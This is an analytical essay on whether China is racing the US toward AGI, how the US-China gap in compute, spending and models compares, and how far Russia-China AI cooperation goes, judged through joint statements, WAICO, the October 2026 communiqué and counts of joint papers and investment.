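The drafters probably meant AGI, though they promised only to look into it. Transformer prefers the more modest meaning, broad usefulness across society, but the state news agency Xinhua used "artificial general intelligence" in its English report on the draft, *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026). The rest of the plan also supports the stronger meaning. The drafters separately call for the development of "general-purpose large models", which already exist, so they would not need to explore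 paths to them.

Elsewhere, the document includes a firmer commitment to "build a brain-inspired general intelligence system" (Euclera's English translation, *15th Five-Year Plan*). It appears in a list of frontier science projects, under brain science, after new treatments for brain diseases. AI has a separate entry, which covers chips, software and algorithms. The same list includes nuclear fusion, a deep-sea space station and asteroid defence. This looks more like a long-term research ambition than a plan to beat the US to AGI in the next few years.

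### Chips as evidence of intent

Plans are easy to announce, so how the government uses scarce chips may be better evidence. Transformer argues that a serious state effort to reach AGI by Silicon Valley's method of training ever larger models would require the government to centralise compute, and that it has made no concerted move to do so.

The Five-Year Plan includes a national computing network, which pools chips from data centres around the country. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China explains in the DigiChina forum that the network is meant to get more out of existing chips by sending work to underused data centres. This helps with running many small jobs but much less with training a frontier model, because developers keep the chips in a training run close together so that they can constantly exchange results. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society notes in the same forum that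 the planners will also explore building "ultra-large" computing clusters. If China builds them and reserves them for one or two developers, Transformer's argument will be much weaker.

A lack of state-centralised compute does not settle whether a country is racing to AGI. American companies train their frontier models in their own data centres, and the US government does not centralise compute for them, so by that test the US would not be racing either.

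After Washington relaxed its controls on the H200, a powerful chip made by the American company Nvidia, the Chinese government restricted imports to favour its own chip industry, according to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*. A government that expected the first country with AGI to dominate the world within a few years would probably take every good chip it could get. Beijing's choice makes more sense if it expects a long competition in which relying on American suppliers is the greater danger. By the same reasoning, Rendall and colleagues conclude that the US was not consistently racing either, because it allowed the sales.

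### Evidence that China wants AGI

Some Chinese companies are openly pursuing AGI. Transformer lists the chief executives of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba among those who have said so, and Amadori and colleagues cite a Bloomberg report that Alibaba's Eddie Wu called AGI the company's primary objective. Brookings treats Wu and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, as exceptions in an industry that talks much less about AGI than America's does. Graylin also thinks few Chinese laboratories are pursuing it, perhaps "one or two". But the exceptions are important, because Alibaba is one of the country's largest technology companies and DeepSeek is China's most famous AI laboratory.

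They also expose a weakness in Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument. If the race to AGI is between companies, a Chinese company can enter it without any instruction from Beijing, as DeepSeek seems more or less to have done. Graylin says DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund that had bought a cluster of chips for trading and needed another use for them when the government restricted that kind of trading. He says officials didn't know or care about DeepSeek until its models attracted attention around January 2025.

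Transformer replies that these companies invest only a fraction of what their Western rivals do. Zhipu has raised around $2 billion in total, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI. This gap is good evidence that Zhipu is less likely to win the race, but weaker evidence about what Zhipu wants, because a company with huge ambitions and poorer investors would also invest less.

The case that the Chinese state also wants AGI comes mainly from William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang of CSET, who previously managed the collection of Chinese scientific material for the US government. Hannas and Chang (2023), in *Comments presented to the United States Senate AI Insight Forum*, cite a July 2022 CSET study that identified ten major Chinese efforts to reach AGI through large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, which came out several months later. They add that China also funds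 research into approaches that need much less data, and that most foreign observers have ignored this research.

A later CSET commentary responds to American writers, including Eric Schmidt, who praised China for concentrating on practical applications. It accepts that China is ahead in spreading AI through society, but argues that the state never gave up on AGI and is pursuing both. The routes to AGI it lists include large models, brain-inspired AI, systems that connect brains to computers, and "embodied" AI, which learns by acting in the physical world through robots and other machines. Several leading Chinese scientists think embodied AI is the likeliest route to an early form of AGI. For them, a programme to put AI into robots and whole cities is also AGI research, so a plan full of applications does not prove that Beijing has other priorities.

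Transformer uses much the same facts to argue the opposite. It cites Zhu Songchun as evidence that Chinese thinking is too varied to fit the American story. Zhu runs a state-backed AGI institute in Beijing and doubts that larger language models will be enough. CSET's argument is more convincing, since people who disagree about how to build AGI can still share the goal of building it. But CSET has not shown that China is in a hurry. Governments often fund several approaches to a distant scientific goal without a deadline, and P1 is about a contest to be first.

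China's military programmes show more urgency. According to the defence publisher Janes, the Five-Year Plan prioritises the armed forces' move to "intelligentised" warfare, with an emphasis on AI and on unmanned and autonomous systems. American commanders have good reason to worry about this, but it is evidence of an arms race, which does not require AGI. Chorzempa also finds military metaphors such as "storm heavily fortified positions" in the plan's passages on technology, along with references to "fierce international competition". He compares this language to that of Trump's AI Action Plan. Both governments clearly believe they are competing in technology, whatever they think of AGI.

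### Reading intent from public texts

Nearly all of this evidence is public, and a government with a secret AGI project would leave it out of a published plan. Rendall and colleagues allow for this, writing that China is not obviously trying to beat the US to superintelligence, "at any rate in public".

Hannas and Chang thought in 2023 that the US was badly placed to find out more. They estimated that the country had fewer than 100 analysts who could follow Chinese science in the original language, while China had some 100,000 people monitoring foreign science and technology. They were asking Congress for a new monitoring centre at the time, so they had a reason to stress the shortage. Still, if Americans know as little about Chinese AI as they suggested, neither side of the debate can be sure whether Beijing is racing.

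Indirect signs are hard to interpret. Amadori and colleagues mention reports that Chinese authorities warned the country's AI leaders not to travel to the US, in case the Americans detained them or pressed them for secrets. The government evidently thinks these people know valuable things, but it would think so in an ordinary commercial rivalry too.

However, a secret project to train frontier models would need many chips and a lot of electricity, which are harder to hide than a policy. The best guess from public evidence is that China's leaders want AGI eventually but are not organising the country to get it first. Rendall and colleagues warn that American talk of a race might persuade them to change their minds. They could do that much faster than they could build chip factories, so it also matters how far behind they would start.

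### How far behind China is

American officials usually give the gap in months. In April 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent put the US lead at three to six months, as reported in the Miami Herald's *Scott Bessent has an urgent message for all Americans*. "If we don't win in AI, then it's game over", he added. A month later, the Commerce Department estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind.

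A lag in months usually means how long ago the best American model reached a Chinese model's current score. The lag depends on the test and the models compared. The Commerce Department judged a single model. Bessent spoke at a newspaper's event, and the report of his remarks doesn't explain how he reached his estimate.

Another measure is how many of the best models each country makes. In March 2026, Chinese developers had made seven of the top 28 models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, according to Caixin Global. They do especially well with open-weight models. Alibaba's Qwen series is now more popular than Meta's Llama, once the industry standard, according to Brookings. But success with open-weight models doesn't show much about how far Chinese developers are from the American frontier, because the developers of most top American models keep the weights private.

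Open-weight models are also an incomplete measure of what China can do. Graylin says that Tencent, ByteDance and part of Alibaba keep some or all of their models closed, and that ByteDance makes the best video generator in the world.

The gap in compute is much wider. Kahl estimates that American firms control about 70% of the world's total, seven times as much as Chinese firms. Bessent put the current US share lower, saying it had risen from 30-something to 50-something percent and would reach 70% to 80% within a few years. They may have been counting different things, since American companies also own data centres abroad, but on either figure the US has at least half.

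Whether China can narrow this gap depends on how many good chips it can make. Graylin describes a Chinese food delivery company that trained a model with 1.6 trillion parameters on 50,000 chips from Huawei, the country's leading chip designer. So Chinese developers can train a very large model without American chips. But one cluster is little evidence of how many chips China can make in a year, and this one is small compared with the clusters of hundreds of thousands of chips that Brookings says American companies have been building. Schaefer thinks advanced chipmaking in China is now an engineering problem that the state can do little more to speed up. Brookings expects Chinese developers to stay behind on compute for the foreseeable future unless export controls or China's chip industry change significantly.

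The difference in spending is larger still. Graylin says that the US spends over $1 trillion a year on AI and China $50 billion to $80 billion, or 12 to 20 times less. Brookings puts 2026 spending at $650 billion for Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft alone. Amadori and colleagues mention one of China's largest announcements, 1 trillion yuan for AI and robotics from the state-owned Bank of China. That is roughly $140 billion, about a fifth of what the four American companies planned to spend in 2026.

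China leads on some measures of use. According to Brookings, developers have downloaded Chinese models more often than American ones from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. Chinese factories installed about 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, compared with about 34,000 in American factories, according to another article from the Council on Foreign Relations. If the race is about diffusion, the US may have to catch up.

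### Why the measures disagree

Chinese developers can be only months behind with about a seventh of the compute and less than a tenth of the money partly because following takes less of both than leading. One shortcut is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a better one. Anthropic has reported that three Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek, distilled its models on a large scale, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also reported distillation attacks. Distillation helps a developer stay close to the leader but is less useful for overtaking it, because a developer in the lead has no better model to copy.

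Brookings thinks distillation probably explains only part of Chinese laboratories' progress, because it has limits and the laboratories have also published real improvements in efficiency. Some of their models use only a fraction of their parameters for each word, and others store parameters as less precise numbers to save memory. Export controls gave the laboratories a strong reason to make their models more efficient.

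Test scores can also make a large gap look small. Graylin says that Chinese models come within 2% or 3% of American ones on benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing AI models, and concludes that the US is overspending. But his own rule of thumb is that each tenfold increase in compute roughly halves a model's error rate.

Suppose the leading model scores 98% on a test, an error rate of 2%. By Graylin's rule, a rival with a tenth of the compute would have an error rate of 4% and score 96%. With 12 to 20 times less compute, which is his estimate of the difference in spending, the rival would score between 95% and 96%, trailing the leader by about the gap he reports. On a harder test where the leader scores only 60%, a rival with a tenth of the compute would score 20%.

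This is only an illustration, since much of the spending does not go to training, and Graylin thinks better algorithms now matter more than extra compute. But it shows that scores on an easy test can be close despite a very large difference in resources. Finding out whether China has nearly caught up would require tests that the best models still often fail.

Comparisons also leave out models that companies have not released to the public. In April 2026, Anthropic was giving only a few selected organisations access to Mythos, the model Bessent praised as a way to keep the American lead. A ranking of publicly available models would therefore have understated that lead.

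Even when the lag in months is measured accurately, the difference in capability it represents depends on how fast AI is improving. A model six months behind can do nearly everything the leader can when progress is slow, but may lack several important new abilities when progress is fast. The difference in capability could therefore grow while the lag stayed the same or even shrank.

The best measure also depends on the contest. For a bank choosing a chatbot, price and present quality matter most, and Chinese developers are already strong competitors. For armies, the number of drones may matter more than any benchmark. In a race to AGI, compute is probably a better guide than the current lag, at least if the American theory is right. On that theory, larger models lead to AGI, and AI then does much of the research on its successors. The country with seven times the compute could run far more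 AI systems doing that research. If the Chinese scientists who favour embodied AI are right instead, data centres matter less, China's robots and factories matter more, and none of the usual measures would show who was ahead.

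## What counts as cooperation and what Russia and China have signed

P2, the claim that Russia and China are joining forces in AI, is easy to defend if any friendly statement counts as joining forces, but much harder if the two countries have to build something together. Putin's remark in March 2023 that they "can become world leaders" supports the claim only in the first sense. The two governments have signed many documents since then, and some are more specific.

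### Five levels of cooperation

To test P2, it helps to separate five levels of cooperation, from the lightest to the weightiest:

- Declared intention: leaders or officials announce that they want to work together. The text of a speech or joint statement is enough to establish this.
- Agreed mechanism: the governments set up a body or a procedure, such as a working group or a joint fund. The evidence would be its rules, its members and a record of its meetings.
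- Trade in goods or models: one country supplies the other with chips, software or trained models. Customs records or contracts would show this, as would a product that runs on the other country's technology.
- Joint development: people in both countries do research or build a system together. They would leave co-written papers, shared code or a joint budget.
- Pooled frontier capability: the countries combine their chips, data and best researchers to train frontier models. The evidence would be a shared data centre, a transfer of unpublished weights, or a frontier model with developers from both countries.

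Countries do not have to go through these levels in order. A Russian company can buy Chinese servers even if no working group exists, and officials can meet in a working group for years without building anything. A Russian company that downloads a Chinese open-weight model gets much the same benefit as a customer, so it makes sense to count downloads as trade too.

P2 requires at least joint development, because trade alone is not joining forces. P3, the claim that cooperation materially strengthens the two countries against the US, does not require joint development, because enough trade in the right goods could make an army stronger.

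News reports often leave the level of cooperation unclear. A headline such as "Russia and China to cooperate on AI for hospitals" could accurately describe any of five situations. The two health ministers may have told reporters that they would like to work together, or they may have set up a working group that meets twice a year. Russian hospitals may have bought Chinese software for finding tumours in scans, or engineers in Kazan and Shenzhen may be developing such software together. Or the two governments may have put their best chips and researchers into a single laboratory to train a frontier model, with hospitals as its first users. The US would face a new competitor at the frontier only in the last case.

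Real headlines can be just as vague. The China Daily headline *China, Russia eye ties in AI, other frontier sectors* (2026), about a meeting between the two prime ministers in October 2026, would fit any of the five levels. Parlamentskaya Gazeta, the Russian parliament's newspaper, gave its report on the same meeting a more precise headline, *Россия и Китай договорились обмениваться опытом регулирования искусственного интеллекта* (2026), which means "Russia and China have agreed to exchange experience of regulating artificial intelligence".

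### From 2019 to the Sberbank instruction

In June 2019, Xi and Putin signed a joint statement in Moscow on a partnership "for a new era", and the two countries made 2020 and 2021 years of scientific, technical and innovation cooperation. For AI, a themed year is little more than a declared intention to cooperate. It consists mostly of conferences, exhibitions and visits, and leaves no mechanism behind unless the organisers create a committee or fund that continues after the year ends.

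The joint statement of March 2023, which Koffler cites, is also a declaration of intent. According to *China and Russia unite for technological and innovative collaboration*, from the Russian software industry association RUSSOFT, its main promise on AI is to "explore new models of cooperation" (new ways of working together) in AI and several other sectors. RUSSOFT may be paraphrasing, since it lists 6G among the sectors, while the text that Dai and Nebenzia sent to the UN has 5G.

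Two governments can keep a promise to explore something by holding one meeting, even if they then decide to do nothing. Because such a promise is very hard to break, it is weak evidence of cooperation.

In instructions that the Kremlin published on 30 December 2024, Putin told the Russian government and Sberbank, a state-controlled bank that also develops AI, to work with China on AI research and development. He also told them to consider publishing an international journal of the results, according to Konstantinovsky (2025) in *China-Russia Relations*, a monthly summary from the Council on Foreign Relations. Ten days later, Voice of America reported that the president of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute had spoken of Chinese plans to increase cooperation with Sberbank.

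Russian officials have to take a presidential instruction more seriously than a line in a joint statement, but it binds nobody in China. Together, the instruction and the institute president's remark declare an intention to cooperate and name a partner on each side. This makes it easier to check whether the partners follow through, because their cooperation would produce a journal, a research team or a product. The AI passages of the prime ministers' communiqué of October 2026, the most detailed later document, mention neither Sberbank nor a journal. Sberbank's search for Chinese chips is better known, but buying chips is trade. Konstantinovsky nevertheless begins the summary by stating that the two countries "are strengthening their cooperation on AI technology", which the two announcements don't establish.

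### The joint statement of May 2026

Putin visited Beijing on 19 and 20 May 2026, four days after Trump's summit there. He and Xi issued a joint statement of around 10,000 words, on subjects from missile defence to pet food. Friends of Socialist China's *China and Russia agree joint statement on Further Strengthening Comprehensive Strategic Cooperation* includes a machine translation of the Chinese text.

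The summit achieved less than the length of the document suggests. Lozinskaya (2026), of the Asia Society Policy Institute, counts around 40 agreements, but OSW found that the only concrete economic one was for a second railway line at a border crossing. Putin left without the gas pipeline contract he wanted most. PISM's *A Strategic Partnership with Borders* (2025), a Polish study of earlier joint statements from 2022 to 2025, found discrepancies in the documents and in what the two countries then did.

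The two presidents made three main promises related to AI, one each on software, a new international organisation and military uses.

On software, they "agreed to explore the establishment of a software cooperation mechanism" to help build digital infrastructure. *Putin and Xi Plan for Co(de)dependence*, a newsletter post by fromcyberia on the digital parts of the statement, quotes an English version with even weaker wording, in which they agree to "explore the possibility" of establishing one. Promising to consider a mechanism does not take the two countries up a level, though a working one would. The mechanism would also be for software in general, so it might do very little for AI.

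fromcyberia notes that Russia and China had not discussed software development as an area of cooperation before, and gives two reasons to expect little from it. Russia has replaced much of its Western software with programs based on open-source code, but mostly code from Western or international teams rather than Chinese ones. Russian security officials also know about the threat of Chinese espionage and probably do not want Chinese software in their country's industry. China's officials are probably just as wary of Russian code.

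Five months later, in October, the prime ministers promised to keep strengthening cooperation on open-source software and encouraged developers to build projects together, but their passage on this does not mention a mechanism. Either the two governments were still exploring the idea or they had quietly dropped it.

In the statement, Russia "welcomes China's initiative" to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). This wording expresses public approval but doesn't commit Russia to anything, including joining. Still, fromcyberia sees it as a formal acceptance of Chinese leadership in AI, because the statement includes no comparable Russian initiative for China to welcome.

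In the sentence most likely to alarm an American reader, the two sides "reaffirmed further cooperation on the military application of artificial intelligence technology" (machine translation), both bilaterally and in international forums. This could mean that they will develop military AI together or that they will discuss how to regulate it.

The only forum that Xi and Putin name is the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons, where members of a UN convention discuss rules for such weapons but do not develop them. The next sentence of the statement is also about diplomacy, namely coordinating positions in international organisations. *Russia–China Summit signals deepening cooperation across AI, industry, and digital economy* (2026), from the digital policy newsletter Digital Watch, nevertheless takes the stronger view that the two countries intend to collaborate on developing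 and applying military AI. Lozinskaya also finds the pledge alarming.

Digital Watch overstates another part of the same document, reporting that Russia and China will "merge" their satellite navigation systems when they promised only to make the systems complement each other. The milder reading of the military sentence is therefore more likely, though the reference to bilateral cooperation means the stronger one is still possible. Under either reading, the sentence declares an intention and doesn't show whether the two armies are actually working together on AI.

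### WAICO

Within two months of Russia's welcome, on 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish WAICO, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Russia's digital development minister, Maksut Shadayev, signed for Moscow, according to the state outlet Sputnik's *Russia and China Move to Shape a Fairer Global AI Order* (2026). The signatories became founding members of WAICO, an independent intergovernmental organisation based in Shanghai. It aims to promote international cooperation on AI and its governance, so that AI is "beneficial, safe and fair".

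WAICO is an agreed mechanism and the firmest commitment in the record so far. Stan (2026), in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, describes the agreement as a treaty, which is a more serious commitment than a joint statement. WAICO also has a headquarters and a list of members, and it can keep working when Xi and Putin are not discussing AI.

Russia's founding membership is still weak evidence for P2. Russia joined on the same day as Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Indonesia, and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, attended the ceremony. If founding membership meant joining forces with China in AI, those four countries would have done so too. Xinhua describes an organisation for cooperation and governance, and mentions no shared laboratory, chips or models.

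WAICO could matter more in the competition over whose AI other countries adopt. It gives China a permanent place to discuss AI with governments in Asia, Africa and Latin America, where American companies also want customers. Russia is another large country to include, but Indonesia or Brazil would be at least as useful to China for this purpose.

In September, two months after the signing, Russian foreign ministry spokeswoman Maria Zakharova said of WAICO that China had created an interesting platform, that Russia had supported it, and that the two countries would therefore "work together here too", but she named no project. Mamonova (2026), in *Захарова*, reported the remark for Russian state media under a headline that promised close cooperation in AI.

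### The prime ministers' communiqué of October 2026

Chinese premier Li Qiang and Russian prime minister Mikhail Mishustin signed a joint communiqué in St Petersburg on 21 October 2026. Parlamentskaya Gazeta reported that the two countries would follow developments in AI together and share their experience of regulating it. The Chinese text, Xinhua's *中俄总理第三十一次定期会晤联合公报（全文）* (2026), contains much more.

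Most of the communiqué lists things the two sides "agreed" to do, and the verb after "agreed" shows how much they promised. Agreeing to "follow" (关注, *guanzhu*) trends in AI only commits officials to paying attention, while agreeing to "exchange" (交流, *jiaoliu*) experience commits them to meeting and telling each other what they have done. Such exchanges take little effort and usually happen, but they do not produce an AI system or require either side to change its laws.

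Other promises are more demanding:

| Promise | What would show that they had kept it | Level if kept |
|---|---|---|
| Draw up and approve working rules for an expert committee on AI | Published rules and a first meeting | Agreed mechanism |
| Hold an international academic conference on AI in China in 2027 | The conference | Agreed mechanism, if it becomes regular |
| Have Russian officials study China's experience with civilian AI, starting in 2027 | A first visit or seminar | Agreed mechanism, if it becomes regular |
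| Align AI standards and draft international ones together | A joint proposal to a standards body | Joint development of rules, not of AI |
| Support joint research projects in AI | Projects with money and named researchers | Joint development |
| Run joint pilot projects in federated learning | A trained model | Joint development |

Russian and Chinese officials already have a regular channel for AI, several layers down in the bureaucracy. It is an AI working group under a subcommittee of the commission that prepares the prime ministers' meetings. The expert committee is to operate within this working group. The communiqué does not record what the group has achieved.

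The federated learning pilots are the closest thing in any of these documents to building AI together. The prime ministers want them in industry, environmental protection and medicine. In federated learning, several institutions train one model without sharing their data. Suppose a Russian and a Chinese hospital want software that finds tumours. Each receives a copy of the same model and trains it on its own scans. The hospitals send only the changes in the model's parameters to a coordinator, who averages them and sends back the updated model. They repeat this until the model stops improving.

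If the pilots go ahead, they will be real joint development, and P2 will be true in a modest sense. But software for reading scans is a long way from a frontier model and takes far less compute to train. The pilots would also use federated learning, which suits partners who want a shared result but cannot or will not hand over their data. Countries pooling their frontier capability would have to share much more than parameter updates, and the AI passages contain nothing about shared chips, shared data centres or a joint general-purpose model.

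In October, the pilots and joint research projects were still only promises. The conference and the first exchange of officials are due in 2027, so it is too early to say how many of these promises the two governments will keep. One passage suggests that their mechanisms for cooperation can lapse. Five months after the two ministries responsible signed a new memorandum on innovation, the prime ministers resolved to resume the China–Russia Innovation Dialogue "as soon as possible" by holding its fourth session, which implies that it had not been meeting on schedule.

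Some of these plans would mainly transfer knowledge from China to Russia. Russian officials are to learn from China about civilian AI, but the communiqué includes no promise that Chinese officials will study Russia's experience. This fits Koffler's concession that Russia lags behind.

### What the two governments agree on in AI governance

Russia and China agree most closely on who should make the rules for AI. In May 2025, Xi and Putin signed a joint statement in Moscow that supported a central role for the UN and stressed respect for national sovereignty and each country's laws, according to Xinhua's *China, Russia support UN's central role in AI governance* (2025). A year later, they also opposed the use of AI "as a geopolitical tool" by countries that want to keep a "hegemonic position".

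Sovereignty here means that each government decides for itself how to regulate AI on its territory. The prime ministers repeated the principle in October 2026, when they promised to regulate AI under their own laws and exchange information about those laws. The principle suits two governments that tightly control what their citizens can read online, because it protects both safety rules and the censorship of chatbots' answers.

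But the same principle limits how far they can cooperate, because a government that wants control over its own AI has reason to avoid relying on AI from even a friendly country. In July 2026, the month Russia joined WAICO, Putin signed a law that introduced the legal categories of "sovereign" and "national" AI models and set requirements for domestic ones, according to Parlamentskaya Gazeta. fromcyberia concludes that both countries' preoccupation with digital sovereignty naturally limits their partnership.

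The UN is an attractive place for the two governments to discuss AI because every member has one vote in the General Assembly, where developing countries are a large majority. China has used this well, sponsoring a resolution on helping countries build AI capabilities. The Assembly adopted it unanimously, so the US did not vote against it. In the 2025 statement, Russia praised this effort and welcomed a Chinese action plan on the same subject, China Daily reported. Russia also said it was willing to work through a group of supportive states at the UN and an AI centre that China runs with BRICS, a group of large emerging economies.

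Asking for a central role for the UN is somewhat at odds with founding a separate organisation in Shanghai. China has tried to reduce this tension by committing WAICO to the purposes of the UN Charter, and Guterres's presence at the signing suggests that the UN did not see the new body as a threat. The two positions will be harder to reconcile if WAICO starts to write its own rules.

Xi and Putin objected to "hegemonic" uses of AI without naming the US, although they named it elsewhere in the same statement to condemn its missile defence plans. fromcyberia has no doubt that they meant the US. American export controls are an obvious target of the objection, because they restrict both countries' access to advanced chips.

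This agreement is probably sincere, because both governments would gain from weaker American control over technology. It also takes little effort, since diplomats can coordinate votes and speeches without sharing chips or researchers, and the two countries have taken similar positions on internet governance for years. A common position at the UN therefore shows that Russia and China want the same rules, but it is weak evidence that they are developing AI together.

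Russia and China's language on sovereignty could still affect the prospects for a coordinated pause in AI development. Each country would want to verify that the others were complying, perhaps by inspecting data centres or monitoring how developers use their chips. A government that insists on regulating AI entirely under its own laws could reject such checks as interference. But Russia and China have accepted outside inspection in some arms control treaties, so their language on sovereignty does not rule out inspection for AI.

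## Civilian cooperation measured: papers, money, chips and models

If Russia and China are joining forces in AI, signs of it should appear outside official documents. Their scientists should be writing papers together, investors in each country should be funding companies in the other, and Chinese chips and models should be turning up in Russia.

In *Headline or Trend Line?* (August 2021), Margarita Konaev and five colleagues at CSET looked for the first two signs to find out how much joint AI work lay behind the two governments' publicity about their cooperation. The study's figures stop before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, but nobody appears to have published a comparable study since.

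### How to count a joint paper

Anyone who counts joint AI papers has to decide which papers are about AI and which countries they come from. *Identifying the Development and Application of Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Text* (Dunham et al., 2020) describes CSET's approach to the first problem. CSET trained software on papers whose authors had labelled them by subject when posting them online, then used it to pick out AI papers in much larger databases.

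Researchers usually handle the second problem by looking at where the authors work. According to the notes to Our World in Data's *Annual scholarly publications on artificial intelligence* (2026), CSET's current data link authors to the country of their institution at the time, whatever their nationality, so a Russian professor at a university in Shenzhen counts as Chinese. A paper by authors in several countries counts once for each country. A paper by ten people in Beijing and one in Moscow therefore counts as Russian–Chinese, just like one with an equal number of authors in each city.

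Konaev's team found 296 AI papers from 2010 to 2019 with authors in both Russia and China. Common subjects included pattern recognition, computer vision and remote sensing, the study of the Earth from satellites and aircraft.

The count includes only papers in English. Language can greatly affect such counts, which is why CSET added a large Chinese-language database to its general collection of scientific papers. Language probably matters less for joint papers, because Russian and Chinese scientists who work together often need English as a common language. But the count still leaves out joint work published only in Russian or Chinese, and all secret work.

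These papers count as joint development, the fourth of the five levels of cooperation, though mostly on a small scale. They give Russia and China no exclusive advantage, because American engineers can read them too.

### Fourteenfold growth and a share below 0.1%

Russian and Chinese researchers published 14 times as many AI papers together in 2019 as in 2010. But the 296 papers they published together over the decade were less than 0.1% of China's AI papers in that period and about 2% of Russia's.

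Joint papers could grow fourteenfold in nine years and still make up less than 0.1% of China's AI papers because there were so few of them. If they grew at a steady rate, about 34% a year, a ten-year total of 296 means there were about six in 2010 and about 80 in 2019. Both numbers may be slightly too low, because growth sped up after 2016. If 296 papers were less than 0.1% of China's total, Chinese researchers must have published more than 296,000 AI papers in the decade, so an extra 74 joint papers a year would make almost no difference to the total.

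The headlines "Russia–China AI research grows fourteenfold" and "Fewer than one in 1,000 Chinese AI papers has a Russian co-author" would therefore both be correct. Breaking Defense's *STRATCOM Commander Warns Of China-Russia Coordination; Report Details AI Collaboration* (2021) combined the study with an American admiral's warning about a "rapidly growing threat". The body of the article reported that the number of joint papers was tiny.

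The growth rate is some evidence for P2, the claim that Russia and China are joining forces, because it shows that their scientists were working together more often. The share is evidence against P3, the claim that this materially strengthens them, at least for China, because the 296 papers made up less than 0.1% of China's AI research.

Konaev and her colleagues note that AI research was growing worldwide. According to CSET's *Russian AI Research 2010 to 2018*, Russian universities were also under pressure to publish in journals that international databases cover, so some of the growth may come from work that would previously have appeared outside those databases. But these explanations probably do not account for all of it. Using a much narrower definition of AI papers, Kotsemir (2024), of the Higher School of Economics in Moscow, found in *Публикационная активность в области ИИ* ("Publication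 activity in AI") that the world total roughly tripled between 2010 and 2019, while Russia's rose nearly sixfold, from 78 to 454. Russia's joint papers with China apparently grew faster than both totals.

Chinese scientists wrote around 38,000 AI papers with Americans, nearly 129 times the 296 they wrote with Russians. CSET's ratios imply that Russian scientists also wrote more papers with Americans, about 730, or two and a half times the number they wrote with Chinese colleagues. By this measure, the US and China were much closer partners in AI than Russia and China were, so the 296 joint papers are weak evidence of an alliance.

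US–China papers grew at a slower rate, but from a much larger base. Stanford HAI's *China and the United States* (2022) reported that the number of these papers had quintupled since 2010, to 9,660 in 2021. If Russian–Chinese papers had continued to grow by 34% a year after 2019, they would not reach 9,660 until about 2035.

Such comparisons across studies are rough because there is no standard definition of an AI paper. MERICS's *AI entanglements* counts 64,325 US–China papers for 2010 to 2021. The National Science Board's *Artificial Intelligence Publication Output and International Collaboration* (2023) counts only 13,631, although it covers a longer period, 2003 to 2022. But no plausible change of definition would close the gap of 129 to one.

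### Investment before the war

Konaev's team counted private investment deals in which money from one country went into an AI company in the other. They found 12 deals from 2016 to 2019 with disclosed values, totaling $879 million, and five more with undisclosed values.

| Year | Disclosed AI investment between Russia and China |
|---|---|
| 2016 | $182 million |
| 2017 | $517 million |
| 2018 | $100 million |
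| 2019 | $80 million |
| 2020 | None |
| January 2021 | More than $300 million |

Konaev and her colleagues describe an upward trend in investment, but this depends on where the series ends. Investment fell every year from 2017 to 2020, so data ending in December 2020 would have shown a collapse. There were few deals, and those with disclosed values averaged about $73 million, so one or two large deals could greatly increase a year's total. This makes it hard to identify a trend.

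Most of the money went from Russia to China. Russian investors put it into e-commerce, self-driving technology, and medical services and robots, while Chinese investors in Russia preferred internet services, telecommunications, robotics and facial recognition. A Russian stake in a Chinese online shop may be profitable, but it does not bring AI expertise to Russia. The direction of the investment also does not support the idea that China is building up a weaker ally.

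American investment in Chinese AI was again much larger, at $13 billion in 2017, though it had fallen to $1.3 billion by 2020. Russian investors put more money into American AI than into Chinese AI.

The figures cover only disclosed deals. According to ETO's *Country AI Activity Metrics*, CSET's current investment data come from Crunchbase, a commercial database of companies and their funding. Such a database can miss private agreements, and it is not designed to record what a company like Huawei spends on its own laboratories abroad.

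Huawei was the most visible foreign investor in Russian AI, according to War on the Rocks. In June 2020 it promised to develop AI with Russian partners at its Moscow laboratory, train Russian programmers to use its Ascend chips, and set up university courses. These promises were more substantial than most of what the governments had signed, but they would not appear among the 12 deals.

### Papers and investment since the invasion

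The invasion gave Russia and China a strong reason to work together more. There seems to be no published count of their joint AI papers for any year after 2019, and no newer total for AI investment between them. CSET updated its public database of national AI activity, ETO's *Country Activity Tracker*, in December 2025, so someone may be able to produce newer figures from it. For now, the best evidence comes from broader figures.

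Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.4 million AI papers published between 2000 and 2025. They call the period since 2022 one of "strategic bifurcation", in which politics increasingly shapes who works with whom. Given this trend, one would expect Russian scientists to work more with Chinese colleagues.

Science|Business reported that in 2023 China overtook Germany and the US as Russian scientists' most frequent partner on papers across all fields. But the number of joint Russian-Chinese papers fell from 3,538 in 2022 to 3,280 in 2023. Late additions to the database would probably raise the 2023 figure by a few hundred, making the trend roughly flat. China's share rose mainly because Russians were publishing less overall and had lost many of their Western partners. Times Higher Education's *Russian research 'increasingly isolated' amid Ukraine war* (2024) also found that links with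 China had stayed static.

Papers can take years to appear, so many published in 2023 came from research that began before the war. The figures also cover everything from physics to medicine. By Kotsemir's count, Russian AI papers nearly doubled from 454 in 2019 to 854 in 2023, so the number with Chinese co-authors may have doubled too without any closer partnership.

In March 2022, Konaev told Fortune that she expected Huawei to gain market share in Russia and to find it easier to recruit Russian AI engineers. She may have been right about the engineers. Alexander Nozik, a physicist in Moscow, told Science|Business two years later that Chinese companies such as Huawei had stepped up their research in Russia. On the commercial side, however, *Russia-China Economic Relations*, published by the German foreign policy institute SWP, reports that China's digital giants cancelled several projects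 in Russia because they feared secondary sanctions, which Washington can impose on foreign companies for dealing with sanctioned Russian ones.

Both accounts can be correct. A Chinese company can quietly hire a few hundred programmers, but a large data centre or cloud contract is easy to notice, and a company with American customers or suppliers has a lot to lose.

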